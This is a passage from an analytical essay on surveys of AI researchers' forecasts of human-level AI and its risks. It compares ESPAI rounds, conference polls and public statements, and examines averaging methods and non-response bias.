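| Kruel | AGI researchers | 2031 | 2033 | −2 |
| AGI-09 | AGI researchers | 2040 | 2033 | +7 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | AGI researchers and others | 2050 | 2033–2062 | Within range |
| Klein | Futurists and others | 2050 | 2030–2062 | Within range |
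| AI@50 | AI researchers and others | 2056 | 2051–2062 | Within range |
| Bainbridge | Others | 2085 | 2062 | +23 |

AI Impacts concludes that surveys produce later dates. Its estimates of the gap vary: "on the order of a decade" beside the table, roughly zero to two decades in a shorter account, and less than a decade in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*. It calls the comparison rough and non-rigorous, and did not try to control for most variables.

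A more serious problem with the comparison is that Kruel's interviews count on both sides. AI Impacts mentions the overlap but doesn't discuss how large it is. According to its page on Kruel, 27 of his interviewees are in the dataset, which contains only 41 statements made since 2000. If both counts refer to the same version of the data, about two thirds of the recent "public statements" are answers that Kruel solicited by email. The AGI-09 row would then mostly compare one set of solicited answers with another. Mixing solicited answers into the statements should make the two sides look more alike, so the real gap could be larger than AI Impacts estimates.

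The way AI Impacts dates the statements probably also hides some of the gap. A survey usually asks for the year in which AI becomes as likely as not, whereas a public statement may be about some later year. If someone expects AI by 2030 but is asked only whether it will exist by 2060, and agrees, the dataset records a prediction of 2060.

However, the largest difference in the table, 23 years in the Bainbridge row, may not be real. That row uses 2062 as the median for people who are neither AI researchers nor futurists, but another AI Impacts table gives that group's median since 2000 as 2101, based on six people. With 2101, the Bainbridge survey's date would be 16 years *earlier* than the statements' median. The AI@50 date of 2056 is also doubtful, since the median answer was "more than 50 years", so 2056 is only a minimum.

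I expect volunteered predictions to be somewhat early. This comparison is weak evidence that they are, but it is very little help in estimating by how much, so it doesn't justify adding ten years to an AMA answer.

 

AI Impacts offers several reasons why volunteered predictions would be early. People write books and articles to say something surprising, so those with ordinary views tend to stay quiet. This alone would favour very late dates as much as very early ones, but someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to talk about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers have more reason to listen.

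Compilers can add to the effect. In a public bet, Kurzweil said a machine would pass the Turing test (by passing for human in conversation) by 2029 and Mitchell Kapor said it would not, but the original dataset listed only Kurzweil's side as a prediction. Even a careful compiler can end up with too few late predictions. If ten people write books about the year 2050, those who expect AI before then will mention it, but those who expect it later will probably leave it out.

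Most of these pressures are weaker in a survey. People usually agree to take part before they see the questions, they answer anonymously, and they don't need a reason to bring the subject up. But people who are optimistic about AI progress are more likely to become AI researchers, and this affects their survey answers as much as their other statements. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that this could make predictions decades too early. Comparing researchers' statements with survey answers can't reveal the bias, because both would be too early.

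The forecasting company FutureSearch keeps a current tracker of predictions. Any such collection, including the MIRI dataset, leaves out people who never published a predicted date.

### Polls at conferences and online

At AGI-09, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel polled 21 participants. Most expected human-level AI in the coming decades, and the organisers concluded that people should take seriously the possibility that it will arrive fairly soon. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that 18 of the 21 also answered follow-up questions by email, which gave the organisers some of the reasoning behind the answers, as an interview would. The poll was small, though, and an AGI conference may attract people who already expect AGI soon.

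Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, so readers can see how much the choice of group matters. They asked a fixed-probabilities question about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as a machine able to do most jobs no worse than an ordinary person would, a lower bar than ESPAI's.

| Group | Replies / invited | Response rate | Median year, 10% | Median year, 50% | Median year, 90% |
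|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 / 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two AGI conferences, 2012 | 72 / 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 / 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 / 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 / 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Participants in the AGI conferences had the highest response rate and gave the earliest median date for a 50% chance, 2040. They were 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who replied, and the median for all respondents was also 2040. The other three groups gave dates eight to ten years later. For what eminent AI researchers thought in 2013, 2050 is a better figure, though it comes from 29 people.

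*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a poll from a small 2026 meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. One reader commented that such a group selects for high concern about AI and probably, to a lesser extent, for particular views on timelines. The poll can still show how much these leaders disagree with one another.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, by Julian Michael and colleagues, reports the results of the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey. The survey asked people across the field of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, whether they agreed with a series of statements. It received 480 responses, and 36% of participants agreed it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The word "plausible" is as vague here as "substantial"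 was in Michie's poll.

Michael and colleagues also asked participants to guess how many of their peers would agree with some of the statements. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but participants had guessed 47%. Researchers can evidently be quite wrong about what other researchers think, which is a reason to be careful when an interviewee or AMA host describes the opinion of the field.

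The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked a broader group about scaling in a survey of 475 people for its 2025 Presidential Panel, in which 24 researchers reviewed the state of the field. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 67% of participants were from academia and 53% from North America, so people inside companies, where most of the scaling happens, were a minority. According to the panel's report, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

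News coverage changed the wording. In TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, zohaibahd described the item as about adding computing power and data to current models, which is a narrower reading of "approaches". Live Science's headline, *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, went further. "Unlikely to yield AGI" doesn't imply a dead end, because an approach can fall short of AGI and still contribute a large part of what eventually gets there. About a quarter of respondents didn't choose either of the two negative answers. The item also contains no date, so a respondent could think that scaling won't be enough and still expect AGI within five years, because they expect someone to find whatever is missing.

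Cybernews asked a similar question in an online poll of 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech, 52.4% thought that reaching AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. These respondents seem less sceptical than those in the AAAI survey, but the difference may reflect the question and the sample rather than a change in opinion. Someone may doubt that scaling will succeed without believing that a fundamental breakthrough is necessary, and Cybernews included anyone who had published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning, including preprints. Of its respondents, 43.7% were in Europe and 21.4% in North America.

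The answers also suggest that respondents had different ideas of AGI, although Cybernews defined it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 23 people said AGI already existed, but only about 20 said current methods were enough to reach it, so at least three people must have thought AGI existed without being sure that existing methods could produce it.

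Cybernews also asked about the pace of frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced models. Of those who answered, 39.2% wanted it to slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is probably the same poll, since the Cybernews figures for a slowdown and a halt add up to 54.9%.

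If it is the same poll, "stopping" omits that the halt would be temporary, and there is a majority only if the two answers are combined. With about 100 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, so the true share could be below half. Playtech doesn't say how many researchers it invited, so we can't tell how many saw the poll and ignored it.

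## Surveys sent to authors at leading AI conferences

ESPAI is the longest-running survey that recruits participants from a list of authors. AI researchers answered nearly the same questions in its four rounds, which took place both before and after the launch of ChatGPT.

### Writing to the authors

For the 2016 and 2022 rounds, the organisers wrote to authors at NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 they added ICLR, a third big machine learning conference; AAAI and IJCAI, which cover a wider range of AI topics; and the journal JMLR. They write to every author whose contact details they can find, about 20,000 people in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample, which suggests that adding venues had little effect on the results.

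The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so people who worry about AI had no special reason to accept. To raise the response rate, the organisers also announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents about $50 each. According to AI Impacts, they tested the questions by asking trial respondents to say aloud, while taking the survey, what they thought each question meant and how they were arriving at an answer. This catches questions that people misread. It is less likely to reveal that two equally clear wordings produce different answers, so the survey also includes several wordings of some questions.

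The survey takes 15 minutes, which is too short for one person to answer every question, so most questions go to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. In 2023 each person was asked about four of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a top-40 pop song, which gave around 250 estimates per task. The HLMI question got 1,714 answers and the FAOL question 774. Because assignment is random, the people who answer a question don't differ systematically from other respondents, but smaller groups give less precise results. If about half of a group holds some view, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points with 250 answers and just over two with 1,714. Comparisons with 2022 are affected most, since only 149 people answered that year's general question about extinction, which gives a margin of eight points.

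AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all the questions repeat those of 2016 and 2022, so new wording can't explain much of the change in the answers. Much of the change might come from differences in who responded, because each round starts from a new list of authors.

### From three points to one date

The gamma curve that the analysts fit to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities has the density

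$$f(t)=\frac{t^{k-1}e^{-t/\theta}}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}},\qquad t>0.$$

The fitted curve has only two adjustable parameters, the shape $k$ and the scale $\theta$, so it usually can't match three points exactly.

The curve also covers years the respondent said nothing about. In the fixed-years version, the last date is usually 50 years ahead. The 2023 round put a 50% chance of FAOL 93 years ahead, so for about half of the respondents the curve at that point is extrapolated from their answers about the next 50 years. The 50% date for HLMI is 24 years ahead, within the range the questions covered, so I would trust it more as a record of what respondents think.

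Reading the 50% date off the average of everyone's curves can give a very different answer from averaging the respondents' own 50% dates. Take two people whose curves have the shape $k=1$, which makes them exponential. If $m$ is the number of years until a person sees a 50% chance, their curve is $F(t)=1-2^{-t/m}$. Let $m$ be 10 for one person and 100 for the other. The mean of the two medians is 55 years. The average of the two curves is

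$$\bar F(t)=1-\tfrac12\left(2^{-t/10}+2^{-t/100}\right),$$

which reaches one half when $2^{-t/10}+2^{-t/100}=1$, at about 26 years. By then the first person puts the chance at 83.5% and the second at 16.5%.

The two methods differ because a probability must lie between 0% and 100%, whereas a date can be arbitrarily late. Suppose the second person changes their median from 100 years to 1,000. The mean of the medians rises from 55 years to 505, but the averaged curve reaches 50% at about 49 years instead of 26. Averaging curves therefore stops a few extremely late dates from dominating the result.

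Averaging gives the people with early dates a lot of influence over the start of the curve. In the original example, the average reaches 10% in just under three years, and nine of those ten percentage points come from the person with the 10-year median. The survey's 10% date for HLMI, 2027 in the 2023 round, probably also depends heavily on the respondents who expect HLMI soonest.

The averaged curve gives the probability you would hold if you picked a respondent at random and adopted their view, which makes sense if you have no idea whom to trust. The median answer better shows what a typical respondent thinks. For full automation of labor in the 2016 round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives median answers of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%, while the averaged curve reached 50% in 2136, 120 years ahead. Averaging may not explain all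 of the 20-year difference, because the medians appear to come from the fixed-probabilities version of the question, while the averaged curve also includes the fixed-years version, which produces later dates.

In December 2024 AI Impacts (2024) published Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data, which gives a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. In the original analysis, the chance by 2048 was at least 50% for HLMI and at least 10% for FAOL, so an equal-weight average of the two curves would be at least 30%. Adamczewski's figure is lower, so he seems to have fitted, weighted or combined the answers differently. The two headline figures, "50% by 2047" and "20% by 2048", both describe answers from October 2023, so the difference between them is not evidence that researchers became more sceptical.

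In the same month, AI Impacts released new charts and the code for the analysis. The anonymised answers are also public, so anyone can try a different rule.

### The dates from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts announced the latest results under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The report's date of 2042 for HLMI reflects what respondents thought at the end of 2024, 21 months before publication, and they may well have changed their minds since. In the announcement, AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, because the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

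The organisers analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 replies. According to Portfolio, they removed the other 472 because those people had received the invitation by mistake. The survey was meant for people who had published at the six venues in 2023. Almost a quarter of the replies were removed, so the mailing list had a serious fault, but keeping them would have been worse because the results would then have described a group that nobody had defined.

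| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date, HLMI | 50% date, FAOL | Median, "extremely bad" outcomes | Median, extinction or similar disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Somewhat higher than later rounds | 2061 | 2136 | 5% | Not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 (after removals) | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | – | 10% |

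The last two columns come from different questions. Portfolio's 10% for 2024 is the answer to the question about extinction or disempowerment, so it doesn't show that the median for "extremely bad" outcomes doubled from the 5% in the other three figures.

Sources also disagree about the HLMI date in the 2022 round. Grace and colleagues give 2060, while Portfolio gives 2059. The difference is probably just rounding, since Grace and colleagues also describe the forecast as 37 years, and 37 years from the summer of 2022, when the survey ran, is the middle of 2059.

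The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely moved in the six years to 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2023 round, and another five years earlier in the fourteen months after that. The 2023 shift was statistically significant among respondents given the fixed-probabilities version of the question. ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 rounds and is an obvious candidate for the cause, but the survey had no question about why respondents held their views.

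The FAOL date at first moved in the opposite direction, from 2136 to 2164, then came forward to 2116 and later to 2098. In every round it is much later than the HLMI date, by 104 years in 2022 and 56 in 2024. This is strange, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. The organisers don't know what causes the gap. Differences between the two sets of questions may explain some of it, but while the gap remains, no single year can represent what these researchers expect.

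Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the remaining distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, and assumed that progress would continue at the same average pace. The median result was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than to the 93 for full automation of labor (FAOL). The calculation ignores acceleration, and 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, which would make the date earlier. However, a single area can reach human-level performance long before machines can do everything.

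The survey counts an individual task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. In 2023 respondents gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Of the 32 tasks that were also in the 2022 survey, 21 had earlier expected dates and 11 had later ones, and the average shift was one year. Most of these tasks were already less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move than the date for HLMI. But the 2023 respondents gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both surveys, even though their date for HLMI was 14 years earlier.

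### How good or bad they expect it to be

For one question in each round, respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. In 2016 the median answers were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for neutral, 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). These add up to only 80% because the analysts took each median separately, so together they don't represent the view of any one typical researcher.

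Most respondents mix optimism with pessimism. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Medians can also hide changes in opinion. The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

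The median answer to the question about extinction or disempowerment doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance rose from about 47% across the three versions of the question asked in 2023 to 51% in 2024. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median jumped from 5% to 10% when that share passed one half. Researchers did become more worried on this measure, but by much less than the doubled median suggests. In 2024, 26% of them gave at least a 25% chance.

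These figures would be very different without a defined population. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, using a question adapted from ESPAI's general extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, ten times as high as the median from conference authors, and the mean was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to come, but the wording, answer format and date also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to selection alone.

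Respondents also considered an argument for an "intelligence explosion", which holds that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. On a separate question, the median respondent put the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically after HLMI at 20% within two years and 80% within thirty.

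Most of the surveyed researchers consider other dangers more pressing than extinction. Grace and colleagues listed eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. In 2023, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for AI making it easy to spread false information, and 79% for the manipulation of public opinion. In 2024 these shares were 83% and 77%. The two scenarios about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals got 46% and 43%. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the answers don't show whether respondents found a scenario concerning because it is likely or because it would be terrible.

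The share of respondents who want society to give more priority to AI safety research grew from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. There was no similar majority for slowing AI progress in 2024. That year, 34% said a faster pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 29% chose the current pace and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% in 2023 to 9% in 2024. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 54.9% favoured a slowdown or a temporary halt, but that poll came almost two years later, reached about a hundred people, and its question was about what should happen to frontier development in particular.

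### Do other surveys of researchers agree?

In September and October 2019, between the first two rounds of ESPAI, Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a survey that closely followed ESPAI's method. They contacted 3,030 researchers and got 524 responses. Some had papers at the 2018 NeurIPS or ICML conferences, and others had taken part in the 2016 ESPAI. Grace and colleagues report that the survey repeated ESPAI's question about the long-run effects of HLMI.

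| Median probability | ESPAI, 2016 | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 2% |

The answers are similar except in the last row. I wouldn't read much into that difference, since a median this low can move from 5% to 2% when a modest number of people pick a different small number. Some of the same people answered both surveys, so the similarity isn't fully independent confirmation, but it does suggest that the 2016 results weren't a fluke of one mailing. Zhang and colleagues were mainly interested in governance, and they also asked what researchers would do if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Of those who answered, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out in public.

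O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, started from a much broader list of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories on arXiv, a site where researchers share work before peer review, between January 2020 and February 2024. They emailed a random 99,516 of them in the summer of 2024, without offering payment, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. The list includes social scientists who study AI and people who apply AI in other sciences. Of the respondents, 75% said their job mostly involved AI, and about 23% worked in industry or the public sector.

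O'Donovan and colleagues criticise ESPAI for asking researchers the probability of extinction. They think this treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and divided they are, and leaves no room for other ideas of what might go wrong. They instead asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people write whatever they liked.

The 3,718 answers were sorted by hand, each into up to three categories. The largest category was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to only 3%. News reports have contrasted this result with ESPAI's extinction figures, but it depends on how the categories are drawn. A separate category for "alignment and control" holds another 4.0%. If the two don't overlap, a single category for AI escaping human control would have held as many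 as 7% of the answers, about the same as jobs. Merging malicious use and misuse would likewise produce a category of up to about 20%, so no single worry dominates under any of these groupings.

I think the two surveys agree more than O'Donovan and colleagues suggest. ESPAI's respondents also put misinformation well ahead of AI systems with the wrong goals when they rated the eleven scenarios. In O'Donovan's survey, 5.4% of respondents worried about the public misunderstanding AI and 5.1% about hype. In the 2023 ESPAI, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research.

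The criticism is fairer when applied to how people use ESPAI. A headline that gives one median hides the disagreement among respondents, which the paper itself reports at length. The figures for "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" also cover several different catastrophes, and AI Impacts concedes that respondents may have put relatively little of their probability on literal extinction. It still defends asking for a probability, because even a rough number is enough to refute the claim people used to make that nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk.

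The researchers in O'Donovan's survey were far more positive about the benefits of AI than the public. Among the researchers, 87% thought the benefits outweigh or balance the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, the figures were 57% and 28%. The two groups were much closer on harms, and both chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as their top three. The researchers came from around the world while the public sample was only British, but O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences when they looked at their British respondents separately.

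Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and used a statistical method to group them by how they saw risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9%, saw both as high. Another 20.6% were mainly positive and 9.5% were sceptical. This is consistent with the 2023 ESPAI, in which 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. A question that forces people to choose between optimism and pessimism would not capture these mixed views.

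The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 people it classed as AI experts in the United States and American adults in general, and published the results in 2025. According to Portfolio, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. Both groups wanted more regulation.

Pew's 56% is hard to compare with the 68% of ESPAI respondents who in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Pew asked about one country over the next twenty years, whatever AI turns out to be like, while ESPAI asked about the long run for all of humanity, assuming HLMI exists. The 2024 ESPAI estimate gives only about an even chance that HLMI will be feasible within Pew's twenty years, so many of Pew's experts may have been thinking of much weaker systems. In these surveys, most researchers expect more good than harm. These results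 from Pew and from O'Donovan and colleagues don't include a date for human-level AI, so they can't be used to check the 2042 estimate.

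## Who answers and who is missing

About 85% of the researchers who received an invitation to the 2023 ESPAI did not respond. How much this distorts the results depends on the share of people who did not respond and how much their views differ from those of the respondents.

### How much non-response can distort a result

Suppose a share $r$ of the people invited to a survey respond. Let $\bar y_R$ be the respondents' mean answer and $\bar y_N$ the mean answer that everyone else would have given. The mean for the whole group is then $\bar y = r\,\bar y_R+(1-r)\,\bar y_N$. Subtracting this from the respondents' mean gives the non-response bias:

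$$\bar y_R-\bar y=(1-r)(\bar y_R-\bar y_N).$$

In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents gave extremely bad outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a mean probability of 9%. At a 15% response rate, if non-respondents would have said 5% on average, the mean for everyone invited would be 5.6%, which is 3.4 points below the published figure. The low response rate would cause no bias if non-respondents would also have averaged 9%.

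Nobody knows what the non-respondents think, and without some assumption about their views we can learn very little from the survey. In 2023, 38% of respondents, or about 6% of the people invited, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. The share among everyone invited could be as low as 6%, if no non-respondent agreed with them, or as high as 91%, if every non-respondent did. Using 38% as an estimate for the field means assuming that respondents and non-respondents are fairly similar.

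The statistician Xiao-Li Meng expressed the same error in a different form in 2018:

$$\text{error}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma.$$

Here $f$ is the share of the population that answers, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population. The correlation between answering and opinion, $\rho$, is zero if people who answer hold the same views on average as people who don't.

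We can derive the formula by giving each person a number $R$, which is 1 if they answer and 0 if they don't. The respondents' mean differs from the population mean by the covariance of $R$ and the opinion, divided by $f$. That covariance equals $\rho\,\sigma$ times the standard deviation of $R$, which is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, and dividing by $f$ gives Meng's expression. The formula is an identity, so it holds exactly for any survey. But calculating $\rho$ requires the opinions of the people who didn't answer, so in practice we have to guess it.

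Even a small correlation between people's opinions and whether they respond can produce a large error when few respond. If a population is evenly split on a yes/no question, $\sigma=0.5$. With a correlation of 0.02 and 100 responses from 20,000 people, $f=0.005$ and $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}=14.1$. The error is $0.02\times14.1\times0.5$, or about 14 percentage points, so a poll would report 64% instead of the true 50%. With 2,778 responses from 18,459 people, as in the 2023 ESPAI, the square root is 2.38 and the error is about 2.4 points.

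These errors don't shrink the way random sampling error does. With this correlation, the 100 answers are about as accurate as a random sample of 13 people, and the 2,778 answers about as accurate as a random sample of 440.

However, the 0.02 correlation is an assumption, and using it for both surveys makes the smaller one look worse partly by giving it much stronger self-selection. In the larger survey, it would mean that 15.8% of the people who would say "yes" respond, compared with 14.3% of those who would say "no", a ratio of 1.1. In the smaller survey, the rates would be 0.64% and 0.36%, a ratio of 1.8.

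Suppose instead that the ratio stays fixed: worried people are half of the population and twice as likely to answer as everyone else. Their share of the respondents is then

$$\frac{2\times\frac12}{2\times\frac12+1\times\frac12}=\frac23,$$

whatever the size of the sample. The survey overstates the share of worried people by 17 points whether it gets a hundred answers or several thousand.

| Answers | Share answering | Error if the correlation is 0.02 | Error if worried people are twice as likely to answer |
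|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 20,000 (invented example) | 0.5% | 14.1 points | 16.7 points |
| 4,260 of 99,516 (O'Donovan and colleagues) | 4.3% | 4.7 points | 16.7 points |
| 2,778 of 18,459 (ESPAI, 2023) | 15.0% | 2.4 points | 16.7 points |

A large sample does not by itself prevent nonresponse bias. Sending the same email to ten times as many people brings in more answers from the same kind of person. Payment and reminders can help more, because they may persuade people with little interest in the subject to respond.

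### What the 2023 participation tests found

Grace and colleagues tested payment before the main mailing. They offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to a random 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. They report a "substantially higher" response rate in the paid group, without giving either rate, and decided to pay everyone, including the unpaid group. The pilot suggests that payment brought in people who would otherwise have ignored the email, but it doesn't show whether those people held different opinions.

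The organisers started with about 21,800 authors' names and found email addresses for 92% of them. 1,607 of those addresses failed, which left 18,459. The 15% response rate counts only these working addresses. As a share of all the names, the rate is nearly 13%.

Most non-respondents never saw the questions. Only 3,270 people opened the survey, so about 82% of those with working addresses decided not to take part based on the email alone, if they read it at all. The email did not mention risk, but it linked to earlier rounds of ESPAI and named some of the organisers and their affiliations, so a curious recipient could find out more.

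Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. AI Impacts considers the possible bias from this group small, because people could see at most three pages before having to answer, and only the third page mentioned extinction. This is probably right, but the group is large enough to matter in the worst case. Of the respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If all 492 would have given less than 5%, including them would lower that share to 49% and the median to just below its published value of 5%.

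Grace and colleagues report that 95% of those who started answering finished, which, according to AI Impacts, appears to mean that they saw the last question. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The lowest rate was 90%, for the question about when AI could fully automate the job of AI researcher.

Grace calculates how far missing answers could have skewed AI Impacts' median on extinction risk. In the worst case, the 5% who dropped out were the least worried people in the sample, and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5% because so many people gave exactly that answer.

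Only 73% of respondents finished the 2022 survey. If everyone who dropped out was less worried than everyone who stayed, the true median would be the answer at about the 31st percentile of those who finished. Dropout is therefore a stronger objection to the 2022 survey than to the next one.

Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents from their 2023 survey by gender, region, citations, PhD start year, and whether people worked in industry or academia. They guessed these characteristics as best they could from public information.

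| Group | Participation | Opinions of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| People in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Same median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment as academics, 5% |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Fewer expected extremely good or extremely bad outcomes |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited | 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents |
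| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited | Those who had studied there as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others and gave a median of 10% for extinction or similar disempowerment |

The paper's abstract says that "most groups responded at similar rates", which is generous. The industry figure implies that about 10% of people in industry responded, compared with 15% overall. The figure for women is less certain because only about a hundred of the people compared, roughly one in ten, were women.

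These gaps don't seem to have had much effect on the main results. About 39% of the people who answered the HLMI question and gave their region had studied in Asia as undergraduates. If such people were 84% as likely to respond as average, their share should have been about 46%. Correcting for this would make the HLMI date less than a year earlier and the group slightly more worried. Correcting for citations would change very little. People with at least 20 years in their field were somewhat less worried than others, with 48% giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

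Such corrections assume that the industry researchers who answered think like those who didn't, which the comparison can't test. Two people with the same age, employer and citation count may disagree about whether AI is dangerous, and the more worried one may be the one who responds.

To help assess whether people worried about AI were more likely to respond, the organisers asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave a median 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as all respondents. The survey described "very little" as "I can't remember thinking about this", and people who chose that answer are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on the survey to raise the alarm.

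This is the best evidence that campaigners did not produce the 5% median, but it doesn't show what non-respondents think. Among people who have hardly considered the subject, those who find the future of AI intriguing may be more likely to accept the invitation than those who find it silly, and they may also give higher probabilities. This group's 5% figure is also probably based on very little thought, so it is useful for detecting bias but not for estimating the risk.

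People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a higher median of 9%. Either thinking about the risk makes people more worried, or worried people think about it more. The appendix also compares the two groups' answers about extremely bad outcomes, but its tables conflict. In one, 71% of those who had thought more gave such outcomes a chance above 10%. In another, what appears to be the same group has a median of 5%. The 71% figure is probably wrong, because it is also hard to reconcile with the 38% of all respondents who gave at least 10%.

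### The critics and Grace's replies

In October 2025, AI Impacts published Grace's defence of the survey, in which she fully answers the criticisms that rest on misreadings. One of these was that only a handful of people had answered the questions about extinction. The organisers had split respondents among three versions of one question, and in total 95% answered one of the three. 97% also answered a separate question that gave extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

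Another criticism was that the response rate was too low. Grace points to Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. ESPAI did well by this standard, but the comparison only shows that its response rate wasn't unusually low. Its results could still have as much bias as those of a typical survey.

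The low response rate matters more for comparisons between rounds. Between 2023 and December 2024, the rate fell from 15% to 10%, while the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from about 47% to 51%. Even with no change in anyone's views, the share would have risen this much if worried researchers had become about 17% more likely to answer, relative to everyone else. There is no evidence that this happened, but such a small change in who participates would be hard to notice.

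Critics also suspect that people worried about AI are more likely to take part. Grace agrees that this is probably true of AI safety researchers. Some of them know about the survey, and a few wrote to check that colleagues had been invited. But she thinks they are too few to matter, because only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

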